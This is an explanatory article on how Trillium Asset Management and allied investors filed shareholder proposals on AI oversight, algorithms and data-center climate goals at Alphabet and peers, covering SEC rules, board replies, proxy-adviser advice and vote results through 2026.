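# Trillium Asset Management and the investor coalition on AI governance

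## How investors file AI proposals together, and who does what

Trillium Asset Management is a Boston investment firm that uses its clients' shareholdings to press companies on social and environmental issues. Since 2022 it has pressed Alphabet, Google's parent company, on its algorithms, board oversight of AI and data center energy use. It mainly uses shareholder proposals, which are requests from a shareholder, usually advisory, that are voted on at a company's annual meeting.

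Other investors also file such proposals on AI. *Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals*, a survey by Cavé, Hearon and O'Brien for the advisory firm FTI Consulting, counted seven at US companies in 2023 and sixteen in the first half of 2024. The filers were union funds, socially responsible investment firms, religious investors and pension funds. They form a loose coalition, sharing contacts and arguments and sometimes filing together. They have no common membership or program, and no central office decides who files what.

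### Trillium and its owner

Joan Bavaria founded Trillium Asset Management in 1982, under the name Franklin Research & Development, to specialize in socially responsible investing. *About Trillium* lists a 1995 proposal on sexual orientation at Johnson & Johnson, which the firm describes as the first of its kind from an investment manager. Trillium also helped nurture several advocacy organizations. One of them, Open MIC, a nonprofit that campaigns on the conduct of media and technology companies, later became a partner in AI proposals at Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet.

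Perpetual, an Australian financial group, owns Trillium and lists it among its investment "boutiques". Dastoor (2020), in *Perpetual acquires ESG firm Trillium*, reported the completed purchase of the whole firm in July 2020. In September 2026, Perpetual's board rejected a final takeover offer from the Swedish investment company EQT and ended the talks, as Colliander (2026) reported in *EQT:s miljardjakt går trögare*.

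Trillium Asset Management reported $4.6 billion in assets under management as of September 30, 2026, plus $1.1 billion in "model assets", which other firms invest along the lines of Trillium's model portfolios. These sums are small compared with the market value of Alphabet or Microsoft, so Trillium depends on other shareholders' votes. Trillium's *Advocacy & Public Policy* lists a team of five. AI is a small part of the firm's advocacy. Its *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) for one strategy records 106 engagements, of which three concerned AI and 41 came under the heading "Defending ESG", meaning investing that weighs environmental, social and governance matters.

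### From filing to vote

Few shareholders attend an annual meeting. Most vote by proxy: they authorize someone else to cast their votes, and they decide on the basis of the proxy statement, the document a company sends beforehand with the items for the meeting and the board's recommendations. A proposal that is missing from the proxy statement has little chance. Rule 14a-8, whose first version the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1942, therefore obliges companies to print qualifying shareholder proposals there. The steps below applied in the proxy seasons of 2023 to 2025, before the move to repeal the rule. (Proxy season is the stretch of the year, mostly April to June, when most US companies hold their meetings.)

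The SEC's rule *Shareholder proposals* requires a filer to have held at least $2,000 of the company's shares for at least three years, $15,000 for at least two years or $25,000 for at least one. The filer must also promise to keep the shares until the shareholder meeting. Institutions can easily meet these amounts, so for a new shareholder the holding period is likely to be the harder condition.

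A proposal and its supporting statement can total at most 500 words. They must reach the company at least 120 days before the anniversary of its previous proxy statement, so a company that sends out its proxy statement in late April has a filing deadline in late December. If the paperwork has a fixable defect, the company has 14 days to point it out, and the filer then has 14 days to respond. Nearly all proposals are requests to the board, because state law generally leaves the running of a company to its directors and a proposal that ordered them to act would usually be improper.

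Negotiation starts early because Rule 14a-8 requires every filer to offer times to talk with the company between 10 and 30 days after submitting a proposal. If the company makes a commitment that satisfies the filer, the filer withdraws the proposal and the company avoids a public vote. The rule provides no way to enforce such an agreement. A disappointed filer can complain publicly or submit a new proposal the next year, but has few other options.

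A company that wants to avoid a vote can send the SEC's staff a no-action request, which asks them not to object if it leaves the proposal off the ballot. The company must give its reasons at least 80 days before it files its final proxy statement, and it carries the burden of proof. The SEC's rule has thirteen substantive grounds for exclusion. A company may omit a proposal that deals with its ordinary business operations, that it has already substantially carried out, or that duplicates another proposal on the same ballot. It may also omit a proposal on a subject that shareholders recently rejected by a wide margin. A subject voted on once in the past five years must have won at least 5% of the votes to return to the ballot, one voted on twice must have won 15%, and one voted on three or more times must have won 25%.

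Companies could use the ordinary-business ground to exclude most AI proposals, since choosing software is part of running a company. However, a proposal with significant policy implications is generally exempt from this exclusion. The Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) traces that exception to SEC guidance from 1976. SEC staff answers don't bind either side, but in practice they have strongly influenced which proposals reach shareholders.

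If the proposal survives, the board may print its reasons for opposing it, but must show them to the filer at least 30 days before the company files the final proxy statement. The 500-word limit does not apply to the board. Filers can reply at greater length through an exempt solicitation, a public filing that urges other shareholders to vote a certain way without asking for authority to cast their votes. This route dates from 1992, when, according to the Congressional Research Service, the SEC exempted shareholders who do not seek that authority from most proxy solicitation requirements.

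The filer or a representative must present the proposal at the meeting. If neither appears and there is no good cause, the company may exclude all of the filer's proposals for the next two calendar years. The vote is usually not binding, so the board may decline to act even if a majority supports the proposal.

Investors file such proposals anyway because companies sometimes make changes after a proposal is voted down. In 1970 a group of activists lost two votes at General Motors by a wide margin, and within months the company had named its first African-American director and created board committees on its environmental and social record. This does not prove that the votes caused the changes, but it helps explain why campaigners still see value in proposals that lose.

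### What co-filing adds

A proposal has one lead filer, who submits it and negotiates over it, and may have any number of co-filers, who formally join it. The SEC's *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* (2020) states that shareholders cannot add their holdings together, so each co-filer must meet one of the three ownership thresholds alone. Co-filing also does not give the proposal more space in the proxy statement, or any votes beyond those the co-filers would have cast anyway.

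Co-filing has practical benefits. Co-filers can leave the talks to the lead filer, so the company deals with one counterpart and one set of dates. Other shareholders can see from a list of foundations, religious orders and pension funds that the concern extends beyond a single firm. Each co-filer also contributes its own press office and contacts among large investors. If the lead filer's proof of ownership is faulty, a co-filer with valid proof may be able to carry the proposal forward.

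Each person may submit only one proposal per company per meeting, directly or indirectly, so an investor who co-files on misinformation at Alphabet cannot file another proposal there that year. Since 2022 the limit has also covered representatives, so a firm cannot file one proposal for itself and a second for a client. This limit and the ban on duplicates give allied investors good reason to file on different subjects. They did so at Alphabet in 2023 and 2024. Trillium filed on algorithms and then on the duties of a board committee, while Arjuna Capital filed on misinformation and the Canadian organization SHARE filed on advertising.

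### The partnerships and their campaigns

Arjuna Capital, a sustainable investment firm, led the campaign on misinformation. In February 2023 Microsoft released a version of its Bing search engine with generative AI, and users soon found fabrications in its answers. For the annual meeting that December, Arjuna filed a proposal for Microsoft to report on the risks of false information that its AI generates or spreads, and on its plans to reduce those risks. Arjuna filed on behalf of Krist Novoselic, Nirvana's co-founder and bassist and a long-term Microsoft shareholder, who presented the proposal himself.

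Arjuna Capital's *Microsoft Investors Weigh in on Generative Artificial Intelligence’s Mis- and Disinformation Problem* made two main arguments. The first was that Microsoft may be liable for text its own systems write, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from liability for what other people post on them, may not cover it. The second was that investors with diversified portfolios stand to lose if disinformation destabilizes democracy and the economy. This argument is broader, but weaker for a shareholder who cares only about Microsoft's own returns. Microsoft's board replied that the company's existing and forthcoming reports already met the request. Arjuna answered that those reports made general commitments to responsible AI, whereas it wanted an assessment of the risks and of how well the company's measures worked.

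The co-filers were the campaign group Ekō, the investment firm Azzad Asset Management and two foundations, the Meyer Memorial Trust and the Marguerite Casey Foundation. Open MIC's role is less clear, since the same press release calls it a partner in one place and a co-filer in another, and only a co-filer must own shares. Open MIC describes much of its work as persuasion. Before the Meta and Alphabet meetings in spring 2024, it lobbied shareholders, asset managers and proxy advisers, the firms (chiefly ISS and Glass Lewis) that research ballot items and recommend votes to institutions. In July 2024 Open MIC, Arjuna and Ekō filed again at Microsoft, which had by then published its first transparency report on responsible AI.

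The Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE) worked with two pension funds, the United Church of Canada Pension Plan and Denmark's AkademikerPension, to ask Alphabet for a human rights impact assessment of its AI-driven advertising, specifically the algorithms that decide who sees which advertisement. SHARE argued that unchecked targeting can worsen discrimination. (Cavé and colleagues identify the company as Apple, but SHARE itself names Alphabet.) Mercy Investment Services, a Catholic investor, had already made a similar request to Meta three years in a row.

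The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US labor unions, was the most active filer of the 2024 season. It asked Apple, Comcast, Disney, Netflix and Warner Bros. to report on their use of AI and any ethical guidelines they had adopted for it. The New York City Retirement Systems, the pension funds of the city's employees, filed nearly the same request at Paramount, and SHARE filed it at the health insurer UnitedHealth. Unions worry most about AI's effect on jobs, so the AFL-CIO's reasons differed from Arjuna's, but investors who would disagree about the remedy can still support a simple request for disclosure.

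Harrington Investments, a California firm, focused on board oversight. In 2023 it asked Alphabet for an independent assessment of whether the board's Audit and Compliance Committee was equipped to supervise the company's material risks, including AI. In support, Harrington cited the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. This was about as close as the campaigns came that year to raising the fear that advanced AI is dangerous in itself. Harrington's request was far milder than the letter's, since it sought a review of one committee and would not have limited what Alphabet could build.

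The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), an association of religious and other investors, and its offshoot, the Investor Alliance for Human Rights, support several of these investors by coordinating and publicizing the proposals their members file. According to the alliance's *How Will AI Affect Investors?*, members filed 15 proposals on human and digital rights at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon in 2023, and both Harrington and Trillium belong to the alliance. Investors can belong to more than one such network, or to none. SHARE, for example, also works through the World Benchmarking Alliance, a separate network that found in 2023 that only 44 of 200 digital technology companies disclosed any principles for their use of AI.

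### Settling without a vote

Of the 23 proposals that Cavé and colleagues counted, investors withdrew three after negotiating with UnitedHealth, Comcast and Disney. All three were requests for a report on AI use and ethical guidelines. The UnitedHealth case has the fullest public record.

*AI Governance at UnitedHealth Group Incorporated*, an entry in the database of the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), contains the text of SHARE's proposal. SHARE asked the company to publish a report on its use of AI in its operations, the board's role in overseeing it and any ethical guidelines. In the supporting statement, SHARE cited an investigation by the medical news outlet STAT into naviHealth, a company UnitedHealth had acquired, whose algorithms predicted how many hours of therapy a patient would need and when the patient could leave a nursing home. Insurers reportedly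 used such predictions to delay or deny care for older people. SHARE therefore also wanted UnitedHealth to disclose what kinds of data its systems used, for what purpose, and how this affected people.

In March 2024 SHARE announced that it had withdrawn the proposal after UnitedHealth agreed to produce a report in the next quarter on the ethical guidelines, governance structures, guardrails, limits, and complaints and review mechanisms around its AI. The promise was more specific than the formal request about complaints and review, the items most directly related to the denials of care. SHARE said it cared about these because it wanted no automated refusals of coverage and feared that performance targets could push human reviewers to accept whatever the system recommended.

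UnitedHealth published its answer in May 2024, within the promised time, as a section of its annual sustainability report. Cavé and colleagues say the section covers the company's uses of AI, its governance structure, its principles and guidelines, and details of an independent assessment of its responsible-AI program. That is most of what SHARE had formally asked for, and the outside assessment went beyond the request. Cavé and colleagues do not mention limits on the use of AI or a way for patients to complain. SHARE appears to have obtained a real disclosure on governance, but nothing in their description indicates that the company changed how it decides claims.

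The settlements at Comcast and Disney are harder to judge because their terms are vaguer. Both companies committed to improve their disclosure on AI, and the AFL-CIO withdrew its proposals. Before settling, Disney had filed a no-action request to keep the proposal off its ballot, as had Apple. Both argued that the use of AI was ordinary business, and Apple added that the AFL-CIO was trying to micromanage the company. SEC staff refused both requests and concluded that the proposal "transcends ordinary business matters". Disney then settled rather than hold a vote. Apple's shareholders voted on the proposal in February 2024, after which, according to SHARE, the chief executive announced that the company would improve its disclosure later that year. The refusal probably gave the AFL-CIO more leverage at Disney, though Comcast made a similar commitment without a ruling of its own.

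A withdrawal doesn't always mean that the company has made a concession. In spring 2025, UnitedHealth shareholders led by a Catholic order from Quebec withdrew a proposal on how the insurer reviews whether care is necessary. The proposal was not about AI, but its subject was close to SHARE's. Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth shareholders withdraw proposal pressuring company to review utilization management* reports, citing ICCR's announcement, that the company had filed a no-action request and that the SEC "unexpectedly" issued new guidance during the talks between the two sides.

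## What Trillium asked of Alphabet, and how the board answered

### Whistleblowers and algorithms

Trillium's AI proposals grew out of a dispute over how Google treats employees who object to its work. Trillium Asset Management's *Alphabet, Inc* (2020) records that Trillium asked Alphabet's board in 2020 to report on the company's whistleblower policies and consider expanding them. The board reportedly replied that the policies were adequate. That December Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru said the company fired her for questioning an order not to publish a study arguing that AI that mimics language could hurt marginalized groups. Google fired Mitchell, a co-author of the study, in February 2021, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Alphabet Shareholder Requests Stronger Whistleblower Protections for Google Employees*.

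In 2021 Trillium and Open MIC returned with a tougher request. Open MIC's *Alphabet Whistleblower Resolution 2021* (2021) urged the board to oversee a third-party review of how effectively Alphabet's whistleblower policies protect human rights, and to publish a report on the findings. The 2020 version would have let Alphabet assess itself. The supporting statement cited Gebru's dismissal, a protest letter that thousands of employees signed, and federal allegations that Google had illegally fired and surveilled staff involved in labor organizing. It also made a business case, citing a 2019 study that linked more whistleblower reports to fewer government fines and lawsuits. The proposal did not ask about AI itself, but it is relevant to AI because investors can't inspect Google's systems and so depend on insiders who feel free to report problems.

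In its next proposal, in 2022, Trillium asked Alphabet to go "above and beyond its existing disclosures" and publish more quantitative and qualitative information on its algorithms. Management could choose what to disclose, but Trillium Asset Management's *Alphabet, Inc* (2022) suggests covering how algorithms target and deliver advertisements, how often they make errors, and how they affect what users say and experience. Trillium argued that lawmakers in the United States and Europe were already moving toward compulsory disclosure. As evidence of harm, it cited a finding by the news site The Markup that Google Ads blocked advertisers from using 83.9% of a set of social and racial justice terms, and a New Zealand inquiry's finding that YouTube content radicalized the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch.

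Trillium filed the same request in 2023, on behalf of a John Hancock fund. ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, but the suggestions were still about advertising and users' speech. IR Impact's *Investors call on Google bosses to be more transparent on AI* describes the exchange at the annual meeting that June. Jonas Kron, Trillium's chief advocacy officer, named former Alphabet employees who had warned about AI. The board replied that it had to balance transparency against protecting users and their privacy, and that the disclosure would not give shareholders meaningful information and could be harmful. The worry about harm is reasonable for some of what Trillium suggested, since details of how a ranking system works can help people manipulate it, but it is much weaker for error rates.

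### The 2024 request to change a committee's duties

In 2024 Trillium stopped asking Alphabet for information and asked for a change in the board's duties. A request for information does not require agreement on a remedy, and the answer may reveal problems that nobody outside the company knew about. But a large company can nearly always reply that it already publishes a great deal, which leaves the two sides arguing over how much is enough.

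A committee charter is a board's written statement of what one of its committees is for. Anyone can check in a minute whether the board has amended it. An amendment takes almost no effort, lasts longer than any single report, and identifies the directors whom management must brief and shareholders can question. But it gives shareholders no new information about the company's AI, and a board can add the words without changing what it does. It also limits the directors' freedom to divide up their own work.

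Trillium wanted the board to amend the "purpose" section of the Audit and Compliance Committee's charter to make the committee clearly responsible for overseeing Alphabet's AI activities and ensuring that management fully implemented the company's AI Principles. Google had published the seven principles in 2018, and they included avoiding unfair bias, testing for safety and being accountable to people. Trillium argued that competition was weakening them. Its examples from 2023 included a project to have generative AI perform at least 21 kinds of personal and professional tasks, such as giving life advice. It also cited the release that connected the Bard chatbot to users' Gmail, which one commentator called "a mess". The charter already covered data privacy and security, and civil and human rights, so Trillium saw the absence of AI as a gap.

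Alphabet's *Proxy Statement* for the 2024 meeting names two communities of Benedictine sisters as co-filers and mentions others without naming them. Trillium Asset Management's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2024) names only Mercy Investment Services, presumably one of those others.

The board opposed the change as unnecessary. It wrote that the full board discussed AI "regularly and extensively" and that senior management regularly reported to the committee on AI products, plans and risks. It said the charter's broad risk categories already covered AI, and that broad wording let the committee be "nimble and flexible". It added that whether the charter mentioned a topic did not show how much attention the committee gave it.

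The board probably discussed AI often, since the company had reorganized its products around it, but shareholders cannot see the minutes and had to take the board's description on trust. When it opposed SHARE's proposal for a human rights assessment of targeted advertising, the board stressed that responsibility for human rights was "specifically codified in the Audit Committee Charter". It thus treated a written duty as evidence of good oversight in the same document where it treated Trillium's request for one as superfluous.

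Trillium's most concrete argument was that Microsoft had already done this. The charter of Microsoft's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee expressly covered "responsible artificial intelligence". This shows that a direct competitor could adopt such wording without any visible disadvantage, but not that the wording improves oversight. Trillium offered no evidence that Microsoft's committee had prevented a mistake. Arjuna Capital's repeated filings at Microsoft also suggest that the wording did not settle investors' concerns.

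Trillium also argued that a written duty could give shareholders a basis for holding committee members responsible through their votes, in meetings with the company and in court. It suspected that the board opposed the wording to limit its own liability. The argument is strongest for votes and meetings, because shareholders would know which directors to question or oppose. In court the gain would probably be small. Alphabet is a Delaware corporation, and since the *Caremark* decision of 1996 Delaware courts have expected directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor their company, whatever its committee charters contain. Shareholders rarely win such cases because they have to prove bad faith. A charter that named AI might help them show that directors knew they were responsible for overseeing it, but they would still have to prove bad faith.

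Trillium overstated its case when it claimed that Alphabet appeared to meet none of the three forms of AI oversight that the proxy adviser ISS had described as acceptable, apart from "unsupported assertions" in the board's reply. The three forms were responsibility at board or committee level, a director with AI expertise, and an ethics board or similar body. The board had stated publicly that it and its audit committee oversaw AI, which is roughly what the first form requires, and its members included Google's two founders and a computer scientist who had been president of Stanford. Trillium had better evidence in the company's recent record. In January 2024 Google had restructured its small internal AI ethics team after the team lost its leader, which the board's reply did not mention. A month later the chief executive called failures of Google's Gemini model "completely unacceptable".

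### Climate goals and the energy demand of AI

For the 2025 meeting, Trillium went back to asking for information, this time on climate, where Alphabet had set measurable targets. In 2021 the company had announced that by 2030 it would reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions, halve the emissions of its operations and value chain, and run on carbon-free energy around the clock. By 2023 its emissions were 48% higher than in 2019, which it attributed mainly to data center energy use.

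Trillium filed the proposal with Zevin Asset Management and As You Sow, a nonprofit that promotes corporate responsibility through shareholder campaigns. According to As You Sow's *Alphabet Inc*, they asked Alphabet for additional annual disclosure "illustrating if and how it will meet its 2030 climate goals". They suggested that it include a contingency plan, a stress test of the company's strategies, the emissions each strategy would save, and the tons of carbon Alphabet would have to remove to offset its remaining emissions. In ImpactAlpha's *can Big Tech scale AI and still meet climate goals?*, Andrea Ranger, Trillium's director of shareholder advocacy, asked whether Alphabet had a "Plan B" if some of its strategies fell short.

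This was a stronger case for disclosure than the one on algorithms, because the targets, the deadline and the rising emissions all came from Alphabet. Trillium Asset Management's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2025) cites companies that already publish such disclosures. Ball Corporation, a packaging maker, sets out alternative routes to its target in case its assumptions fail, and the utility National Grid publishes the assumptions and uncertainties behind its plan. Trillium added that EU rules, as they then stood, would require a climate transition plan from Alphabet by 2030 anyway.

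The filing is less convincing on the risk to Alphabet's business. Trillium warned that young users might leave for greener companies if they learned that basic AI queries use "multiple kilowatt hours of electricity". That figure is too high by a factor of about a thousand or more, since estimates at the time put an ordinary text query at around three watt-hours or less. The mistake does not affect the main argument, which is based on Alphabet's total emissions.

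The board said that it was already open about the obstacles and was pursuing many options, including new kinds of nuclear and geothermal power. It called a "separate, bespoke report" duplicative and a poor use of resources. Trillium replied that it did not want a separate report and that Alphabet could add the information to its existing ones.

In 2026 Trillium led a similar proposal, but this one did ask Alphabet to "publish a report" explaining how it would meet its climate commitments given the "massively growing energy demand" from AI and data centers. Alphabet's 2024 emissions were 51% above their 2019 level. Alphabet (2026) repeated its objection to a separate report, which was harder to answer now that the proposal explicitly asked for one. The board noted that its latest environmental report identified three areas for reductions: clean electricity for data centers, clean electricity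 for suppliers, and low-carbon construction. It acknowledged that AI made its forecasts less precise. Throughout the reply the board wrote of climate "ambitions", while Trillium had written of goals and commitments. Investors had asked how likely the company was to meet its 2030 targets, but the board gave no estimate.

The change in wording probably reflects a joint campaign. Raimonde (2026), in *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals*, reported that Amazon and Meta faced the same request that spring. Between them, As You Sow, Presbyterian Life & Witness, Mercy Investment Services and Trillium filed the proposals at the three companies. All three boards recommended a vote against because they said their companies already made relevant disclosures. A common text lets investors compare the companies' answers, but it fits each company's existing reports less closely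 than a tailored one would.

Kelly Poole of As You Sow told Raimonde that the companies should ensure that no new fossil fuel plants are built to power their data centers. A proposal could not easily order this, so the filers asked for a report and hoped that having to explain their plans would lead the companies to change them. Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, also saw a governance problem, because in her view a board cannot claim to be committed to net zero while it builds plants that make the climate problem worse.

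### What happened to the committee

Alphabet did reorganize its risk oversight in October 2025, but it did so because of an antitrust lawsuit. Shareholders had sued Alphabet's directors and officers on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit, over Google's alleged monopolistic practices. The two sides agreed on terms in April 2025. The D&O Diary's *Alphabet Settles Antitrust-Related Derivative Suit for $500 Million* (2025) reports that Alphabet promised to spend $500 million over ten years on rebuilding its compliance structure. It also had to create a Risk and Compliance Committee to take over compliance duties from the Audit and Compliance Committee.

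The judge entered final judgment on October 22, 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025) reported the next day. Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* charter and its revised *Audit Committee Charter* carry the same date. A 2023 shareholder proposal reproduced by ICCR (2023) describes the old committee's remit, which can be compared with the new charters.

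| Body | Risks it oversees |
|---|---|
| Audit and Compliance Committee, before the change | Finance and operations; data privacy and security; civil and human rights; competition; legal, regulatory and compliance matters; sustainability; reputation |
| Audit Committee, after the change | Financial matters; operations and infrastructure |
| Risk and Compliance Committee, after the change | Main legal, policy, reputational and operational risks; compliance with laws and regulations |
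| Full board, according to the 2026 proxy statement | Business strategy; product innovation; policy; major litigation; data privacy and cybersecurity |

The investors who complained about the change are right that the board dropped the wording on civil and human rights. Neither new charter mentions AI either. However, the board also dropped data privacy, competition and sustainability, so it did not single out human rights. The practical effect may also be modest, because the same three directors, Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington, sit on both committees.

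Nothing in these documents links the change to Trillium. The lawsuit explains the new committee and its timing, and the plaintiffs' complaint was about competition. The new charters also omit the one thing Trillium had asked for in 2024, an express reference to AI. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Alphabet's $500 Million Settlement Shows Need for Risk Oversight* (2025) saw the case as a reminder of how effectively derivative suits can force internal reform, and advisory proposals look weak by comparison. The case also complicates Trillium's claim about written duties, because the old charter expressly listed competition and Alphabet's shareholders still sued over it. The settlement explains only part of the change, though. It required Alphabet to move compliance duties to a new committee, but published accounts of it do not mention any requirement to drop the words on human rights.

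SHARE, acting for the pension plan of the United Church of Canada, took up the issue for the 2026 meeting with the investment firm Parnassus Investments and the Danish pension company PFA Pension. They asked the board to give the Audit Committee formal oversight of responsible AI development and deployment and of AI risks to human rights. The committee would review important questions of AI strategy, regulation and policy with the full board. The request was close to Trillium's, but it put more emphasis on human rights and asked less of the committee, which would review and discuss how Alphabet applied its AI policies. Trillium had wanted the committee to ensure that management carried out the AI Principles.

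Alphabet replied that the full board oversees AI, including its human rights risks, with help from three committees. The Risk and Compliance Committee covers AI-related risks "as needed", the Audit Committee oversees finance and infrastructure, and the compensation committee handles AI talent. The board said the new structure strengthened its risk management. It defended the broad charters, as it had in 2024, saying they let committees be "nimble and flexible".

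SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) acknowledged that this was the first clear statement of who oversees what since the reorganization. It objected that a reply to a shareholder proposal is not binding the way a charter is, and that splitting AI oversight among several bodies leaves none of them clearly accountable. The second objection has some force because, under the new charter, the Risk and Compliance Committee is not responsible for risks that the full board oversees directly, and Alphabet says the full board oversees AI. A director on the committee could therefore reasonably regard AI as outside the committee's responsibility, at least until the board refers a question to it.

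SHARE also had better evidence about other companies than Trillium had in 2024. It cited a survey by the proxy adviser Glass Lewis showing that 63% of the 100 largest US companies in the S&P index assigned AI to a specific committee, so Alphabet was now in the minority. SHARE could also add Meta, Cisco, eBay and others to the example of Microsoft. But US investors were still divided on the remedy. In the same survey, slightly under half thought such oversight belonged in a charter or similar document.

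The proposal also had flaws. SHARE wanted to assign AI to the Audit Committee just after Alphabet had narrowed that committee to finance and infrastructure, although the new risk committee would have been a more natural choice. In the supporting statement, SHARE used the derivative settlement to illustrate the consequences of weak AI governance, but that case was about competition. In the proposal's text, SHARE also accused Alphabet of removing human rights from both charters, but the risk committee's charter was new and had never included them.

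Events since 2024 have also shown the limits of the remedy both investors chose. In 2025 Google rewrote its AI Principles and dropped a commitment not to pursue technologies likely to cause overall harm, including certain weapons and surveillance. If the board had accepted Trillium's wording, the committee would now be ensuring compliance with a weaker set of principles. A board can also delete a duty from a charter without asking shareholders, as Alphabet's did with civil and human rights. But because the old charter stated that duty, SHARE could see that it was gone and ask the board why.

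## How proxy advisers and shareholders voted

Alphabet's board opposed all of Trillium's proposals, so Trillium had to win over investors, most of whom do not study each item themselves. A large fund votes at thousands of meetings a year and usually has research from ISS, Glass Lewis or both. Cavé and colleagues suggest that this advice could matter more for a new and complex subject like AI than for routine items.

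### What the advisers look for

In *Proxy Paper Alphabet Inc* (2025), its advice to clients for that year's meeting, Glass Lewis reasoned that conscientious directors usually know more about the company than shareholders do. Unless it suspects illegal or unethical conduct, it assumes that directors' decisions serve shareholders, so it expects a proposal to offer a clear benefit. ISS's general policy on social and environmental proposals follows similar reasoning. ISS considers whether the company has already responded adequately, how it compares with its peers, whether it has faced fines or controversies, and whether the request is burdensome or too prescriptive.

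Requests for disclosure fit these tests well because a report costs a large company little and leaves the directors free to decide what to do. An adviser has to conclude that outsiders understand the directors' job better than the directors do before supporting an instruction about how the board should organize itself.

According to Cavé and colleagues, Glass Lewis supported 17 of the 20 AI proposals that reached a vote between January 2023 and June 2024. They knew ISS's position on seven of the proposals, and ISS had supported six of those. Both advisers opposed Arjuna Capital's misinformation proposal at Microsoft because they thought the company already disclosed enough. Glass Lewis also opposed a proposal for Amazon to create a board committee on AI and human rights, which Cavé and colleagues say could look too prescriptive. But it backed Trillium's 2024 request to amend a committee charter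 at Alphabet, probably because the committee already existed and Trillium only wanted to add a duty.

Glass Lewis backed all three AI proposals on Alphabet's 2024 ballot. In 2025, it backed a human rights assessment of targeted advertising and a conservative group's request for a report on AI training data, but opposed Trillium's climate request and a proposal on discrimination by generative AI.

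On climate, Glass Lewis accepted that AI could make Alphabet's plans harder to carry out, since the company had drawn up many of them before it used AI so widely. But it wanted to leave Alphabet room to adapt, and it judged the existing disclosures sufficient. It also found that Alphabet disclosed about as much as Amazon and Meta, though that comparison doesn't show whether Alphabet would meet its own targets, which is what Trillium wanted to know. In explaining its recommendation, Glass Lewis did not discuss Trillium's most specific suggestions, the contingency plan and the stress test.

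The training-data request had stronger evidence of financial harm than Trillium's. Glass Lewis listed lawsuits and settlements over Google's use of personal data and copyrighted images, including one with Texas for $1.4 billion in May 2025. Trillium could cite rising emissions and a deadline, but no comparable payout.

Both advisers have since changed how they work. From March 2025, whenever Glass Lewis recommended voting against a director partly on diversity grounds, it flagged the recommendation so that clients who disagreed could disregard it. In October 2025 it announced that from 2027 it would stop issuing a single house recommendation and offer clients several perspectives instead. ISS had generally supported certain requests for disclosure on climate and human rights, but it began judging them case by case for meetings from February 2026.

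In Executive Order 14366, signed on December 11, 2025, President Trump accused the two firms, both foreign-owned, of using their influence to advance political agendas. The order directs the SEC to reconsider its rules on proxy advisers and shareholder proposals, and the Federal Trade Commission to examine whether the advisers break competition law. The firms can still support AI proposals, but the order gives them a reason to be careful.

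### The results

None of the proposals in the table passed. The percentages are votes in favor as a share of votes for and against. The Alphabet figures for the first two years follow from the company's own counts, in Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) and Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2024). Most of the later ones come from Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) and from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's June 2026 filing. (The 2025 climate figure for Alphabet includes abstentions, which make little difference.)

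| Year | Company | Request | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2023** | **Alphabet** | **Disclosure on algorithms (Trillium)** | **17.0%** |
| 2023 | Alphabet | Human rights assessment of targeted advertising | 18.0% |
| 2023 | Alphabet | Assessment of the audit committee (Harrington) | 8.4% |
| 2023 | Microsoft | Report on AI misinformation | 21.2% |
| 2024 | Apple | Report on AI use and ethical guidelines | 37.5% |
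| 2024 | Netflix | Report on AI use and ethical guidelines | 43.3% |
| **2024** | **Alphabet** | **AI oversight in a committee charter (Trillium)** | **7.4%** |
| 2024 | Alphabet | Report on AI misinformation | 17.6% |
| 2024 | Alphabet | Human rights assessment of targeted advertising | 18.6% |
| **2025** | **Alphabet** | **Disclosure on climate goals (Trillium)** | **8.2%** |
| 2025 | Alphabet | Report on AI training data | 12.4% |
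| 2025 | Amazon | Report on climate goals and data centers | 20.1% |
| **2026** | **Alphabet** | **Report on climate goals and data centers (Trillium)** | **7.4%** |
| 2026 | Amazon | Report on climate goals and data centers | 18.4% |
| 2026 | Meta | Report on climate goals and data centers | 6.9% |
| 2026 | Alphabet | AI oversight in a committee charter (SHARE) | 3.7% |
| 2026 | Alphabet | Report on AI misinformation | 9.3% |
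| 2026 | Alphabet | Report on AI training data | 12.3% |
| 2026 | Alphabet | Report on data governance (Zevin) | 6.0% |

Trillium lost support by moving from requesting disclosure to giving instructions. Its vote fell from 17.0% in 2023 to 7.4% in 2024. A general change of mood cannot explain the drop, because on the same day in 2024 the same shareholders gave 17.6% and 18.6% to the proposals on misinformation and advertising. Glass Lewis had recommended all three. Harrington's 2023 proposal asked only for an assessment of the audit committee and won just 8.4%, so investors seem reluctant to question how a board divides its work even when the request is for information.

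PRI lists six investors that announced their support for the charter change in advance, including Rothschild & Co Asset Management and EdenTree. PRI's *Improving Algorithmic Systems Disclosures at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* lists five that had done so for the 2023 proposal. EdenTree reasoned that the amendment would codify oversight the committee already performed. The board had used much the same point to argue that the amendment was unnecessary.

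The advisers' influence also has limits. Trillium's charter proposal did badly despite Glass Lewis's support, while Arjuna's proposal at Microsoft won 21.2% of the vote against the advice of both firms. The proposals that won the most support, at Apple and Netflix, asked for a general account of how the company used AI and what rules it followed. Glass Lewis links the 2024 proposals at media companies to the previous year's strikes by actors and writers, in which AI was a central issue.

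### Why support fell

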